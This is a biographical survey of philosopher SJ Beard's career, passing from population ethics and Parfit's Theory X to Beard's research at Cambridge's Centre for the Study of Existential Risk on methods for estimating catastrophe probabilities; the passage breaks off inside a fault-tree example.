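# SJ Beard: a career from population ethics to the study of existential risk

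## Education, early policy work and the doctoral thesis, to 2015

SJ Beard is a British philosopher who studies existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They published their early work as Simon Beard and spent about a decade at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In the Foresight Institute's *SJ Beard*, they describe themselves as a research affiliate of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity and author of *Existential Hope* (2025). Their career began in population ethics, one of the most abstract areas of moral philosophy, where they worked on how to rank imaginary populations, and moved from there to practical research on global catastrophes.

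### Oxford, Westminster and the LSE

Beard took a first degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, then a master's in Philosophy and Public Policy and a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics (LSE). Beard's CSER staff profile lists these degrees along with research jobs in the UK Parliament, think tanks and charities, and a spell as a private economics tutor.

Beard recalled the reasons for these moves in a podcast interview, which Hear This Idea wrote up as *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*. Beard traced their interest in philosophy to the computer game *Civilization*, where the first player to research philosophy gets another technology free. They remained interested at Oxford, but much of what philosophers discussed seemed to Beard neither useful nor worthwhile, and Beard wanted to find a way of doing philosophy that was both.

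After graduating, Beard tried policy work as a freelance researcher in the House of Lords, which meant getting a security pass and waiting around meeting rooms in case a peer needed a speech. Beard had never heard of anyone else doing this. The work taught Beard a lot about how people get things done in politics, but "None of these people wanted a philosopher". The LSE master's seemed the course most likely to fix that. Beard met students there with the same ambition, but found "no real answers" to the question of how philosophy could be put to use.

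By this time Beard had little political work left and relied on tutoring for income, so teaching looked like a possible career. Beard had ruled out becoming a politician in earnest, but later stood for parliament. In *The philosopher who tries to do things the Athenian way*, Beard (2017) explained the candidacy by the harm that short-sighted governments may do in the long term.

The LSE awarded Beard's doctorate, though the podcast write-up mistakenly says Beard returned to Oxford for it. When Beard spoke in Stockholm on 18 May 2015, the host, the Institute for Futures Studies, introduced them as an LSE doctoral candidate (*Personal identity and population ethics*, 2015).

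While still looking for a subject, Beard read *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, from cover to cover. "It's my favourite book ever", they told the interviewers. Beard chose to write on its fourth part, about future generations. As Beard remembers it, philosophers then considered the field mature, even a dead end for someone with a new doctorate.

### What population ethics asks

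Population ethics is the branch of ethics that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its theoretical core is population axiology, the attempt to rank possible populations as better or worse. If the same thousand people could be very happy or only mildly happy, and nothing else changes, the first outcome is clearly better. Ranking outcomes gets harder when a choice also affects who will be born.

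Parfit's best-known illustration of the non-identity problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, involves two women. One is pregnant and has an illness that will leave her child with a lasting disability unless she takes a simple treatment. The other is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her illness will have the same effect on her child, but if she waits a few months she will recover and have a healthy one. Most people think the first woman should take the treatment and the second should wait. The first woman should take it because her child will have a better life. The same reason does not apply to the second, because if she waits, a different egg and sperm will meet and she will have a different child. The child she could have had now would have had a life worth living, and its only alternative was never to exist. The problem is that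 her decision not to wait seems wrong even though it is worse for nobody.

The non-identity problem is awkward for person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse, or good or bad, for particular people. Some versions look only for someone made worse off, and when a choice changes who will exist, there may be no such person. Parfit's answer in 1984 was that the change in identity should make no difference to the verdict. The straightforward way to ensure this is to count the total regardless of who benefits, so that, other things being equal, the best outcome is the one with the most of whatever makes life worth living.

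But the total can grow just because there are more people. Suppose we score each life's welfare, meaning how well it goes for the person living it, and a life that scores below zero is not worth living. Ten people at 100 have a total of 1,000. Two thousand people at 1 have a total of 2,000, so the total principle ranks them higher. The principle therefore implies that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. His own version starts from ten billion people rather than ten.

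One could respond by throwing out the total principle. Parfit showed that this is not enough, because the same conclusion follows from three weaker assumptions:

- adding people with lives worth living, at no cost to anyone else, does not make an outcome worse;
- between two populations of the same size, the one with more welfare, shared equally, is better than the one with less, shared unequally;
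- "better than" is transitive, so if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

Population A has ten people, each with a welfare level of 100. Adding ten people at 50, who have good lives and take nothing from the others, gives A+, which seems no worse than A. Moving everyone in A+ to 80 gives B. The first ten people lose 20 each and the second ten gain 30 each, so B has a higher total and a higher average than A+, and no inequality. B seems better than A+, and therefore better than A. The same reasoning can be repeated from B because it does not depend on starting at 100.

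| Population | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 at 100 and 10 at 50 | 1,500 | 75 |
| B | 20 at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |
| B+ | 20 at 80 and 20 at 40 | 2,400 | 60 |
| C | 40 at 64 | 2,560 | 64 |
| Z, after 20 rounds | 10,485,760 at about 1.15 | about 12.1 million | about 1.15 |

Each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by a fifth. At the bottom of the table, ten million people have lives barely worth living. Anyone who accepted each step must judge this outcome better than one in which ten people have superb lives. Parfit called this puzzle the Mere Addition Paradox.

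Philosophers have tried to avoid this conclusion by changing how welfare is combined, but the alternatives usually have other troubling implications. Ranking populations by average welfare blocks the first step, since A+ has a lower average than A. It also implies that a world containing one person in agony at −100 gets better if a million people are added at −99. Another proposal subtracts a critical level, say 5, from each person's welfare before adding up the total. Each life in Z then lowers the total by 3.85, so Z ranks far below A. But on the same theory a single tormented life at −10 lowers the total by 15, while ten mildly good lives at 1 lower it by 40 between them, so adding the tormented life would be better. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion.

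On a third view, each extra good life adds a little less value than the one before, so the combined value of good lives never passes a ceiling. If bad lives have no matching limit, a good world can turn bad merely by growing, even if the proportion of good to bad lives stays the same. This is related to what Parfit called the Absurd Conclusion.

Parfit called the theory he was looking for Theory X. It had to solve the non-identity problem and the Mere Addition Paradox and avoid both the Repugnant and the Absurd Conclusion. He admitted in 1984 that he had not found it, and some later writers argued that nobody could. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, name Arrhenius, Stuart Rachels and Tyler Cowen as the notable ones. Arrhenius had set out the difficulty at length in his Toronto dissertation, *Population Axiology* (2000), where he wrote that the classical moral theories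 all have perplexing implications in this area.

In *Population axiology*, Greaves describes a pattern that the formal results share. A theorist lists several conditions, each hard to deny, and then proves that no ranking of populations can meet them all, so choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

### *Persons and value*

Beard's doctoral thesis, *Persons and value* (2015), argued that a coherent and satisfactory population ethics is possible after all. Alex Voorhoeve, Michael Otsuka and Luc Bovens supervised it. The thesis responded to arguments from Parfit, Arrhenius, Cowen and the American philosopher Larry Temkin. Beard accepted that these arguments "pose a real and significant challenge", and did not treat them as tricks or mistakes in logic.

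If the logic is sound, one of the assumptions must be given up, and Beard rejected two popular proposals for which one. The first is to give up the assumption that populations can be compared precisely. Populations of different sizes may be only roughly comparable, as a great novelist and a great composer are. Neither is better, and one slightly better book would not make the novelist better than the composer. If A and A+ are related like this, B can be better than A+ without being better than A, and the chain of comparisons in the table fails at its first step.

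The other assumption that could be rejected is transitivity. Temkin has argued that what matters in comparing two outcomes may depend on which two are being compared. B could then be better than A+, and A+ no worse than A, without B being better than A. But giving up transitivity creates serious problems, because there may then be no best option, and a person could move through a series of improvements and end with a worse outcome than the one they started with.

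Beard held that, without further evidence, the paradoxes do not justify either conclusion. Voorhoeve, one of the supervisors, had already defended transitivity in a 2003 paper with Ken Binmore. Broome credits them with spotting an error he calls the continuum fallacy, which is roughly to assume that a long run of small steps must reach the far end of a scale, when the steps may shrink and never get there. This defence answers arguments built on long sequences, but it is less effective against the Mere Addition Paradox, where the welfare levels are stipulated and the repeated steps do reach the bottom.

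So Beard looked for a fault in an assumption that most of the arguments rely on, that something can make a life better or worse only if it makes it better or worse for the person living it. On this view, a life's welfare level already includes everything about it that matters for ranking populations. Beard conceded that this is very plausible, since it is hard to see who else a life would be good for.

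The answer in the thesis draws on the philosophy of personal identity. In *Reasons and Persons* Parfit had argued that a person's survival over time consists in psychological links, such as lasting memories, intentions and character traits. These links vary in strength. A woman of seventy may have little in common with the girl she was at eight, whereas the months she once spent absorbed in a piece of research are closely linked. If so, the whole life may be only one of several points of view from which to judge what happens in it. Suppose the girl was wretched for a year and the woman considers her life good on balance. Her later happiness may outweigh that year in the sum of her life, but that does not mean the year has been fully accounted for, since the child who went through it was only weakly connected to the woman who was happy later.

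Beard argued that strongly connected episodes may therefore have a special importance, above all when they involve great suffering or what Parfit called the best things in life. Such an episode adds to or subtracts from the person's welfare in the ordinary way, but it also has a further value that is not counted in their welfare level. Beard held that an all-things-considered judgement of the population should include this value.

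Two lives can therefore have the same welfare level and differ in value. One life at level 1 might be bland throughout, with small pleasures slightly outweighing small annoyances. Another, also at level 1, might include a magnificent decade worth 80 and a dreadful one worth −79. A conventional theory of population treats these lives as interchangeable. On Beard's view they are not, and a table of welfare levels will often contain too little information to show which population is better. This particularly undermines the second of the three assumptions above. More welfare, equally shared, would normally be an improvement, but not if the levelling has destroyed the episodes that mattered most or filled lives with suffering. One of the steps from A to Z can then fail while "better than" remains transitive.

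Beard argued that a theory on which the numbers are not enough can still address the Repugnant Conclusion, a case described wholly in numbers, because extreme numbers reveal something about what the lives contain. Using the figures above, the reasoning would go roughly like this. Someone at 100 must have had many of the best things in life. Someone at 1.15 either had none of them or had them along with enough misery to cancel nearly all their benefit. In the first case Z lacks something that A has in abundance, and in the second Z contains terrible episodes on an enormous scale. Either feature counts against Z but is not visible in its total of 12.1 million.

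The argument works only if enough of the best things outweigh any amount of ordinary welfare. If the great episodes in each A life were worth an additional 1,000 points, A would rise from 1,000 to 11,000, but Z's total would still be much higher. Parfit had already explored a similar view. He imagined the best things disappearing one by one between A and Z, first Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, until only "muzak and potatoes" were left, and he suggested that no quantity of these could make up for the loss.

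In 2005 Arrhenius found a difficulty with all such views, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. Possible days can be arranged in a line from the most wonderful to the most tedious, with each differing from the next by no more than a pinprick in the thumb. If some number of the wonderful days is better than any number of the tedious ones, then somewhere in the line are two neighbouring kinds of day where some number of the first is better than any number of the second. It is hard to believe that a pinprick could matter so much. The objection applies to Beard's version in two ways, because quality and psychological connection both fade by degrees, and a sharp threshold in either looks arbitrary. The natural reply is that the threshold is blurred, but Beard is not well placed to give it, having declined to explain the paradoxes by imprecision in value.

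Another criticism is that the whole effort was unnecessary. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and a group of 29 philosophers, economists and demographers later agreed in the journal *Utilitas* that a theory of population need not avoid it, as one of them explained in *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics*. If they are right, one of the main reasons for wanting Beard's theory is gone. The point about the suffering child would be unaffected, because whether a happy old age fully makes up for a bad year is a question about a single life, and it arises however many people there are.

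Parfit read the thesis shortly before Beard submitted it and asked them to visit him in Oxford. In a later interview, CSER's *SJ Beard, Academic Programme Manager and Senior Research Associate*, Beard called the doctorate "almost entirely theoretical" and said they had strongly believed that their work could have value only if they could apply it to real cases.

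## Working on Parfit's ideas at Oxford and after, 2014 to 2022

Parfit won the Rolf Schock Prize in 2014, as Dancy records in his British Academy memoir, *Derek Parfit* (2020), and Beard travelled to Stockholm for the award events, where they first tried to talk to him. Beard told Hear This Idea that they approached Parfit after the ceremony, said that his book had changed their life and asked to discuss their ideas with him, but he said no. Beard later decided that Parfit had not meant to be rude, because he knew his health was bad and had set aside all his time for thinking, reading and writing. Beard sent him the thesis anyway and kept him informed of revisions. Parfit called the thesis "brilliant" when he invited Beard to Oxford, and the two finally had a long conversation.

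Beard gave this account about six years later, in an interview that Hear This Idea released on 30 September 2020. There is less written evidence. CSER describes Parfit as someone with whom Beard "had previously worked", but doesn't say on what. In a 2019 paper on human extinction, Beard and a co-author thanked Parfit for discussions. Beard's contributor profiles at the University of Cambridge and The Conversation don't mention a post with him.

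Parfit's last papers do not credit Beard either. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit thanked only Jake Nebel and Jimmy Goodrich. He promised to thank others in a longer version, but died before publishing it. The editor's note to his posthumous *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) credits the philosophers Jeff McMahan and Larry Temkin with preparing the text. So there is good evidence that Beard and Parfit discussed their work, but none of these documents shows that Beard was Parfit's research assistant.

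### The Future of Humanity Institute

At Oxford, Beard was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), whose founding director was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Beard worked on "Population Ethics: Theory and Practice", a project led by Hilary Greaves and funded by the Leverhulme Trust. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Topics in Population Ethics*, Thomas (2016) thanks the project's other members: Toby Ord, Theron Pummer, John Cusbert, Daniel Cohen and Beard.

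The project's website, Population Ethics, starts from the common belief that the world has too many people. Whether a smaller population would be better depends partly on facts about food, water and space, but also on whether an extra life has value in itself and how to weigh that value against the effects on people who already exist. Anyone who sets climate policy or healthcare priorities takes a position on these questions, usually without examining it. The impossibility theorems gave the team a further reason to reassess the rival theories.

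Beard told Hear This Idea that it had seemed curious that anyone was hiring in this field, and that they "really stumbled in to the existential risk community" by taking the job. Beard had met nobody at the LSE who knew how to put philosophy to practical use, but people at FHI were doing it. The first thing Beard did at FHI was apply for a longer post at CSER. At Cambridge, they went on working on Parfit's ideas with the philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek.

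### People who never exist

Parfit submitted the 2017 paper, still unfinished, on 1 January that year and died early the next morning. In it he offered a new solution to the non-identity problem. In his example, Clare can conceive now and have a child who will live to forty, or wait and have a different child who will live to eighty. In 1984 Parfit had thought that only an impersonal principle, one that ignores whether an outcome is better or worse for anyone in particular, could explain why she should wait. He now called this "a bad mistake".

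Parfit's new answer was that existing can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. He called the good of coming into existence with a life worth living an existential benefit, and distinguished it from a comparative benefit, which makes someone better off than they would otherwise have been. Eighty years of life would be more good for one child than forty years would be for the other, so Clare benefits people more by waiting, even though not waiting would be worse for nobody. Beard told Hear This Idea that the solution was brilliant and that the vast majority of people think it "makes no sense whatsoever".

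In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) used this idea against the philosophers Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick. Both think that causing human extinction would be wrong, but not because of the loss of future lives itself. Finneron-Burns follows T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only individuals can object to a principle, and only on the basis of their own interests. Finneron-Burns concludes that people who never exist have nothing to object to, because they bear no burden.

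Beard and Kaczmarek rejected one possible reply, that never existing is as bad for a person as having a life that is neither good nor bad. Almost anything we do affects who will be born, so on this view almost every principle would harm countless people who might have existed, and no principle would survive their objections.

Beard and Kaczmarek argued instead that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. If humanity survives, there will be people who are glad to be alive, and they will have a reason to reject a principle that would have prevented their existence. They also pointed out that most people, probably including Finneron-Burns, think we would wrong someone by creating them for a life of misery. If that is right, we cannot rule out a harm or benefit just because it comes from being created.

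This still leaves an enormous number of possible people with claims on us. Beard and Kaczmarek replied that claims to existential benefits may have less weight than the claims of people who exist anyway. Parfit allowed something similar, but only about how we ought to act. He thought both kinds of benefit improve an outcome equally. A contractualist who accepts Beard and Kaczmarek's suggestion would still need to specify how much less weight claims to existential benefits have, which the two did not settle.

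Frick's case rests on the intuition that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. He supports it with John Broome's observation that when we decide how much to spend on road safety, we ignore the descendants of the people we save. Beard and Kaczmarek answered that we ignore all the descendants, including those whose lives would be bad, and that neutrality about good lives cannot explain this. A more likely reason is that we have no idea how their lives will go. When we can predict the effect, as with genetic screening, we do count it.

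They claimed only to have shown that contractualists need not deny that possible people have claims, not to have refuted those who do. In a companion paper, *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argued that extinction would also wrong the dead, because it would make earlier generations' sacrifices for posterity less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that the core of this argument depends on an unsupported assumption about existential benefits. The same objection applies to the 2019 paper, which takes most of its case for such benefits from Parfit's unfinished draft.

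### The biography and the missing book

Beard published a short biography of Parfit on their website in 2020. According to CSER, Beard was trying to reconcile Parfit's highly theoretical philosophy with his insistence on its practical importance. *The culture that was Parfit* (Marginal Revolution, 2020) quotes Beard's description of Parfit as reluctant to commit to an argument until he was certain of it. Parfit circulated long drafts instead, and Beard doubted that "even 1%" of his work had appeared in print.

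Parfit never finished a fourth volume of *On What Matters*, which was to cover future generations. In an extract from the biography on the EA Forum's page *Derek Parfit*, Beard says this does not seem to matter so much, because Parfit had inspired other people to do the practical work.

Beard and Kaczmarek nevertheless tried to work out what the book might have defended. *On Theory X and What Matters Most* appeared in January 2022 in *Ethics and Existence*, an Oxford University Press volume on Parfit's legacy. As far as they could determine, no version of the book survives among Parfit's papers. They worked from his publications and three unpublished manuscripts. They argued that he had left all the components of Theory X without putting them together.

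### Three principles

The first component is the Simple View, which holds that every life worth living is good in itself and that this goodness does not diminish as the number of such lives grows. Parfit needed this to avoid the Absurd Conclusion, which arises if bad lives always count in full but good lives count for less and less as more people live at the same time. If one person in every ten billion has a bad life, an enormous population living within a single century would then be very bad, while the same number of people, with equally good lives, spread over ten billion centuries would be very good. On the Simple View good lives never lose value, so the timing makes no difference.

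But if the value of good lives has no limit, the Repugnant Conclusion seems to follow. The second component, the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, is meant to address this problem. According to Parfit, one outcome is better than another in one way if it benefits people more in total, and in another way if it benefits each person more. If the choice is between n people at level 100 and 2n people at level 50, the totals are equal and the smaller population is better because each person gets more.

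If the alternative is 2n people at level 75, the two parts of the principle conflict. The larger population has a total 50% higher, but each person has 25% less. Parfit thought this case was harder to decide and left it open. He was more confident about an extreme case that compares one million people at level 1,000 with a hundred billion at level 1. The second total is a hundred times larger, but each person has a thousandth as much, and he judged the first outcome better.

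That judgement does not rule out the Repugnant Conclusion. Adding more people at level 1 can make the total as large as we like, while the loss to each person stays the same. Parfit accepted that the principle might still be used in an argument for the conclusion, and thought that another belief was needed to block it.

The third component, the Imprecise Lexical View, supplies that belief. Parfit held that many comparisons have no precise answer, even for someone who knows all the facts. He thought that Bach and Einstein, like the novelist and the composer in the earlier example, were most plausibly "imprecisely equally great", meaning that neither was the greater genius but they were not precisely equal.

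Parfit also held that some goods are lexically better than others, meaning that enough of the first is better than any number of the second, even though more of the second is always an improvement. He thought that lives of high enough quality are lexically better than lives of much lower quality. His idea of quality of life included both welfare and the best things in life, such as creative work, aesthetic experience and deep relationships.

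He tested the view on a version of the Mere Addition Paradox in which the original people gain from the first step.

| World | Who lives in it | Total welfare for each person in A | Level of the best-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | N people at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Raised A Plus | N people at 101 and a million times as many at 95 | 95,000,101 | 101 |
| B | As many people as in Raised A Plus, all at 99 | 99,000,099 | 99 |

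Raised A Plus has N people who are better off than anyone in A, and all the others have excellent lives, so Parfit accepted that it is better than A. B has a higher total than Raised A Plus and no inequality. If B is also better than Raised A Plus, then B must be better than A, and repeating the argument leads to the conclusion that a population whose lives are barely worth living is better than A.

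Parfit rejected the second step. B has more total welfare and more equality, but its best lives are slightly worse, at 99 instead of 101. He claimed that this conflict makes the two worlds imprecisely equally good, so it does not follow that B is better than A. He admitted that this is implausible in itself, since a fall of two points seems too small to matter, but he defended it by arguing that the Repugnant Conclusion is even harder to believe. This defence gives philosophers who accept that conclusion no reason to reject the step.

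In the thesis, Beard declined to infer from the paradoxes that populations are only imprecisely comparable, but the 2022 chapter relies on that idea. This does not necessarily mean that Beard changed their mind, because the chapter reconstructs Parfit's theory, and Parfit's examples of imprecision, such as the comparison of Bach and Einstein, do not come from population ethics.

### Extinction and P-risks

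In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second ends human history, which might otherwise continue for a billion years. Beard and Kaczmarek found that Theory X supports his view, since on that theory future lives add value without limit.

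But the theory does not require us to maximise future welfare whatever the sacrifice. In another of Parfit's examples, people live splendid lives for two thousand years, then the Earth's surface becomes uninhabitable and later generations survive in caves, with lives barely worth living. The earlier generations could stock the caves, which would make their own lives slightly worse but benefit the first people living there much more. Further sacrifices would give smaller benefits to more and more generations, until everybody in history had a life barely worth living.

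Beard and Kaczmarek said that Theory X favours survival in the caves over extinction but does not treat even the first sacrifice as a definite improvement. The two outcomes are only roughly comparable, Parfit's later term for imprecisely equally good. This stops the slide early, but it is an uncomfortable verdict when people could do so much for their successors by giving up so little.

They then changed the example of nuclear war so that the 1% who survive never rebuild civilisation, and their descendants live for millions of years with lives barely worth living. No amount of this welfare could make up for losing the best things in life, so the greater loss now comes in going from peace to the war that leaves survivors. Beard and Kaczmarek called such a loss a P-catastrophe, from Parfit's term "perfectionist value", and the risk of one a P-risk. They argued that people neglect P-risks and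 care too little about preserving what is best in civilisation.

A permanent P-catastrophe could already count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, which covers losses comparable to extinction. Theory X adds a ranking in which avoiding extinction may still matter most, but mainly because extinction would end the best things in life.

### Objections

Thomas, Beard's colleague on the Oxford project, argued that the Simple View and lexical superiority are inconsistent once we consider risk. Let A be a world of excellent lives, Z a larger world of lives barely worth living, and Z+ a world like Z but with ten times as many people. Suppose we can either have Z+ for certain or take a gamble that will almost certainly produce Z but has a small chance of producing A. If that chance is small enough, Z+ seems clearly better.

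Suppose this is already so when the chance of A is one in a hundred. Then, Thomas argued, A can be better than Z by at most a million times the difference between Z+ and Z. But if extra lives never lose value, a world with a trillion times as many people as Z+ must be better than Z by more than that. It would therefore be better than A, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Thomas did not think imprecision helps to avoid this conclusion, because one difference can be more than a million times another without being any exact number of times greater.

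Beard and Kaczmarek dealt with a related objection, that lexical theories let the smallest chance of saving a superior good outweigh any amount of ordinary welfare. Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach had proposed capping the total value of lesser goods. Suppose ordinary welfare can be worth at most 10 in total, and one of the best things in life is worth 20. A 25% risk of losing it is an expected loss of 5, which enough extra welfare can outweigh. But after three such risks, the chance of losing it is about 58% and the expected loss is about 11.6, which no amount of welfare can outweigh, so three risks that are each acceptable alone are unacceptable together.

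Theory X cannot use this solution anyway, because the Simple View rules out a ceiling. Beard and Kaczmarek suggested that the probability of a superior good affects how comparable it is with lesser ones. When the chance of saving the best things in life is small, giving up that chance for more welfare is neither better nor worse, but roughly comparable. Since rough comparability is not transitive, one person may do no wrong by taking such a gamble, while many people who take it together do great wrong.

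This would also block the first step of Thomas's argument, since the certainty of Z+ would no longer be better than the gamble. But Thomas thought that step very hard to deny, and Beard and Kaczmarek would have to deny it even if the chance of A were one in a trillion. They called their proposal promising and said it needed further work.

Another objection is that the theory is elitist and gives too little weight to suffering. In one of the manuscripts, Parfit wrote that the ancient Greeks ought to have abolished slavery even if doing so had prevented most of their great achievements. Yet he thought history would then have been only imprecisely as good as it was. Some readers may find it troubling that he weighed slavery against poetry and architecture at all.

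Beard and Kaczmarek interpreted the passage differently. On the Imprecise Lexical View, no gain in welfare alone could make up for losing those achievements. If abolishing slavery could make up for their loss, even imprecisely, then slavery must be bad in some way beyond its effect on welfare. They concluded that Theory X may include a special concern for suffering, though they admitted that Parfit never clearly said so. On their reading, his belief that slavery was an inexcusable crime depends on what people ought to do rather than on how good outcomes are, so it lies outside Theory X.

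This imprecision might also make the theory too permissive. If neither of two futures is better, we might seem free to choose either. Beard and Kaczmarek answered with Parfit's remark about global warming. If warming would kill many people and its bad effects would predictably be greater than its good ones, we might have a duty to limit it, even if the futures with and without it are so hard to compare that neither is worse overall.

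## Research at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, from arrival to the early 2020s

CSER, founded in 2012, studies existential risks and looks for ways to reduce them. Its researchers work on biological and environmental risks, artificial intelligence and the general problem of managing dangerous technologies.

Beard joined as a postdoctoral researcher on the project "Managing Extreme Technological Risk". The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the work, according to a profile at CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre. Neither this profile nor the University of Cambridge profile gives a start date, but Beard was still an LSE doctoral candidate in May 2015 and was writing about climate change for CSER by 2017, so the move probably came in between.

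Beard's task was to find alternatives to cost-benefit analysis for decisions that affect future generations. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis values each possible result, multiplies that value by the result's probability and compares the total with the cost. Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If we also count a trillion future people, it saves about a million more. Population ethics is supposed to settle which figure to use, but someone still has to estimate the probability.

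Beard told Hear This Idea that the theories they wanted to apply need numbers for populations, welfare and risk, but that "nobody else is providing these numbers". So Beard began to study how people had tried to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe.

### The review of methods

Beard's first collaborator on this was Thomas Rowe, a philosopher at Virginia Tech and CSER. In *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* (2018), Rowe and Beard pointed out that people publish probabilities for different reasons. Some want an accurate prediction, some only want to rank risks, and others want a figure that a group can agree on so that work can go ahead. A number produced for one purpose may be useless for another. For example, Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change includes a widely cited estimate of the chance of human extinction.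 Rowe and Beard say that Stern chose it to give the highest discount rate he thought anyone might justify, so other researchers should not treat it as his best guess about extinction.

James Fox joined them for the journal version, which CSER's website dates to 3 December 2019. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroids to particle physics experiments. They sorted the methods into ten types, including some not yet used for existential risk, and informally rated each on four criteria: rigour (making good use of scarce evidence), handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and utility for policy and communication.

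| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
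| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted averages of opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method wins on every criterion, and the three strongest are all hard to use.

The best-known analytical argument is the doomsday argument, which treats the present as a random draw from all of human history. If humanity is 200,000 years old, there is a 2.5% chance that we are in the last fortieth of its history, with less than about 5,100 years left. The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached this figure in 1993. Another version gives a 20% chance that we will not survive the next century. Neither version uses evidence about particular hazards. Beard and colleagues thought such arguments might still help people choose a starting probability to revise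 as evidence comes in.

Historical data can also mislead. Suppose a kind of asteroid strike has a 0.4% chance of happening each year. The chance of seeing none in a century is then about 67%, so a researcher with a hundred years of records would probably underestimate the risk. Counting near misses helps, but researchers must decide what counts as one. Historical records also can't include any event that would have prevented us from existing, however likely it was.

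Toy models, which multiply a few probabilities together, are also very sensitive to their inputs. To estimate the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby had multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it then escapes. Ron Fouchier had used the same model, but his answer differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million, partly because he thought older accident records did not reflect current safety standards.

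About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on artificial intelligence. Beard and colleagues did not object to using opinion, but they found that few of the people giving estimates had trained in judging their own uncertainty, although most people can learn to do this in a few hours with free tools.

Surveys reduce the influence of any one person, but the averages can be hard to combine. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10%, 50% and 90%. Their overall estimates of extinction from superintelligence are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%, but multiplying the median answers to the two questions gives 25%.

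Above all, Beard and colleagues wanted more structured questioning of experts. The RAND Corporation developed one such method, the Delphi technique, in the 1950s. A panel answers a set of questions, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary with everyone's reasons, and the members revise their answers. A newer variant lets panel members argue with each other directly and does not require consensus.

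The way questions are put to experts also affects their answers. When David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they doubted that it could ever happen. After he challenged them to give a fundamental reason why not, and to think about what such a disease would have to be like, they gave useful answers and broadly agreed. One still called it impossible, but now explained that public health services would always stop the disease in time. None wanted to be quoted, because they feared for their reputations.

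The review recommended this kind of questioning for research on AI risk, where surveys were common but mostly unstructured. It also asked researchers to set out their reasoning, state their uncertainty and stop repeating discredited figures. Individual judgement is still influential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), which refers readers to Beard's review for an analysis of methods, notes that this figure draws on subjective judgements and that Ord meant it to show the right order of magnitude.

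### The exchange with Baum

Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, called the review "excellent" when he announced his reply, which mainly added a discussion of severity. The chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is the chance of the war multiplied by the chance that it would destroy civilisation. Estimating the second chance requires a different kind of research, because it depends on how well the survivors cope. Beard, Rowe and Fox had said that they were leaving severity out, but their collection mixed estimates of extinction with estimates of much smaller disasters, so readers could easily compare figures that measured different things.

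Baum also argued that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be, so better analysis will generally require more resources. He doubted that people always need a probability, because sometimes the decision they have to make will not depend on it. He thought analysts should start from that decision.

In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that rigour trades off against ease of use, but thought the field could easily do better on both. Their review supports this, since writing down one's reasoning takes almost no effort. They were also worried about the term "existential catastrophe", which can be used to describe an event or to judge how bad it is. The two sides were close on the use of probabilities. Beard, Rowe and Fox stressed that the context determines which claims are appropriate, and Beard told Hear This Idea a few months later that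 it rarely matters whether the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is one in 2,000 or two in 2,000, and that what matters is how much we can reduce it.

### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis, which engineers use to find out how a system might fail, can help with that question. The analyst starts with the failure and works backwards, asking what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes. An "or" gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an "and" gate joins conditions that must all hold.

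Here is a small tree with invented numbers. Either of two independent causes could make the food supply fail, and the final event is a collapse of world trade following that failure.

| Event | How to calculate it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
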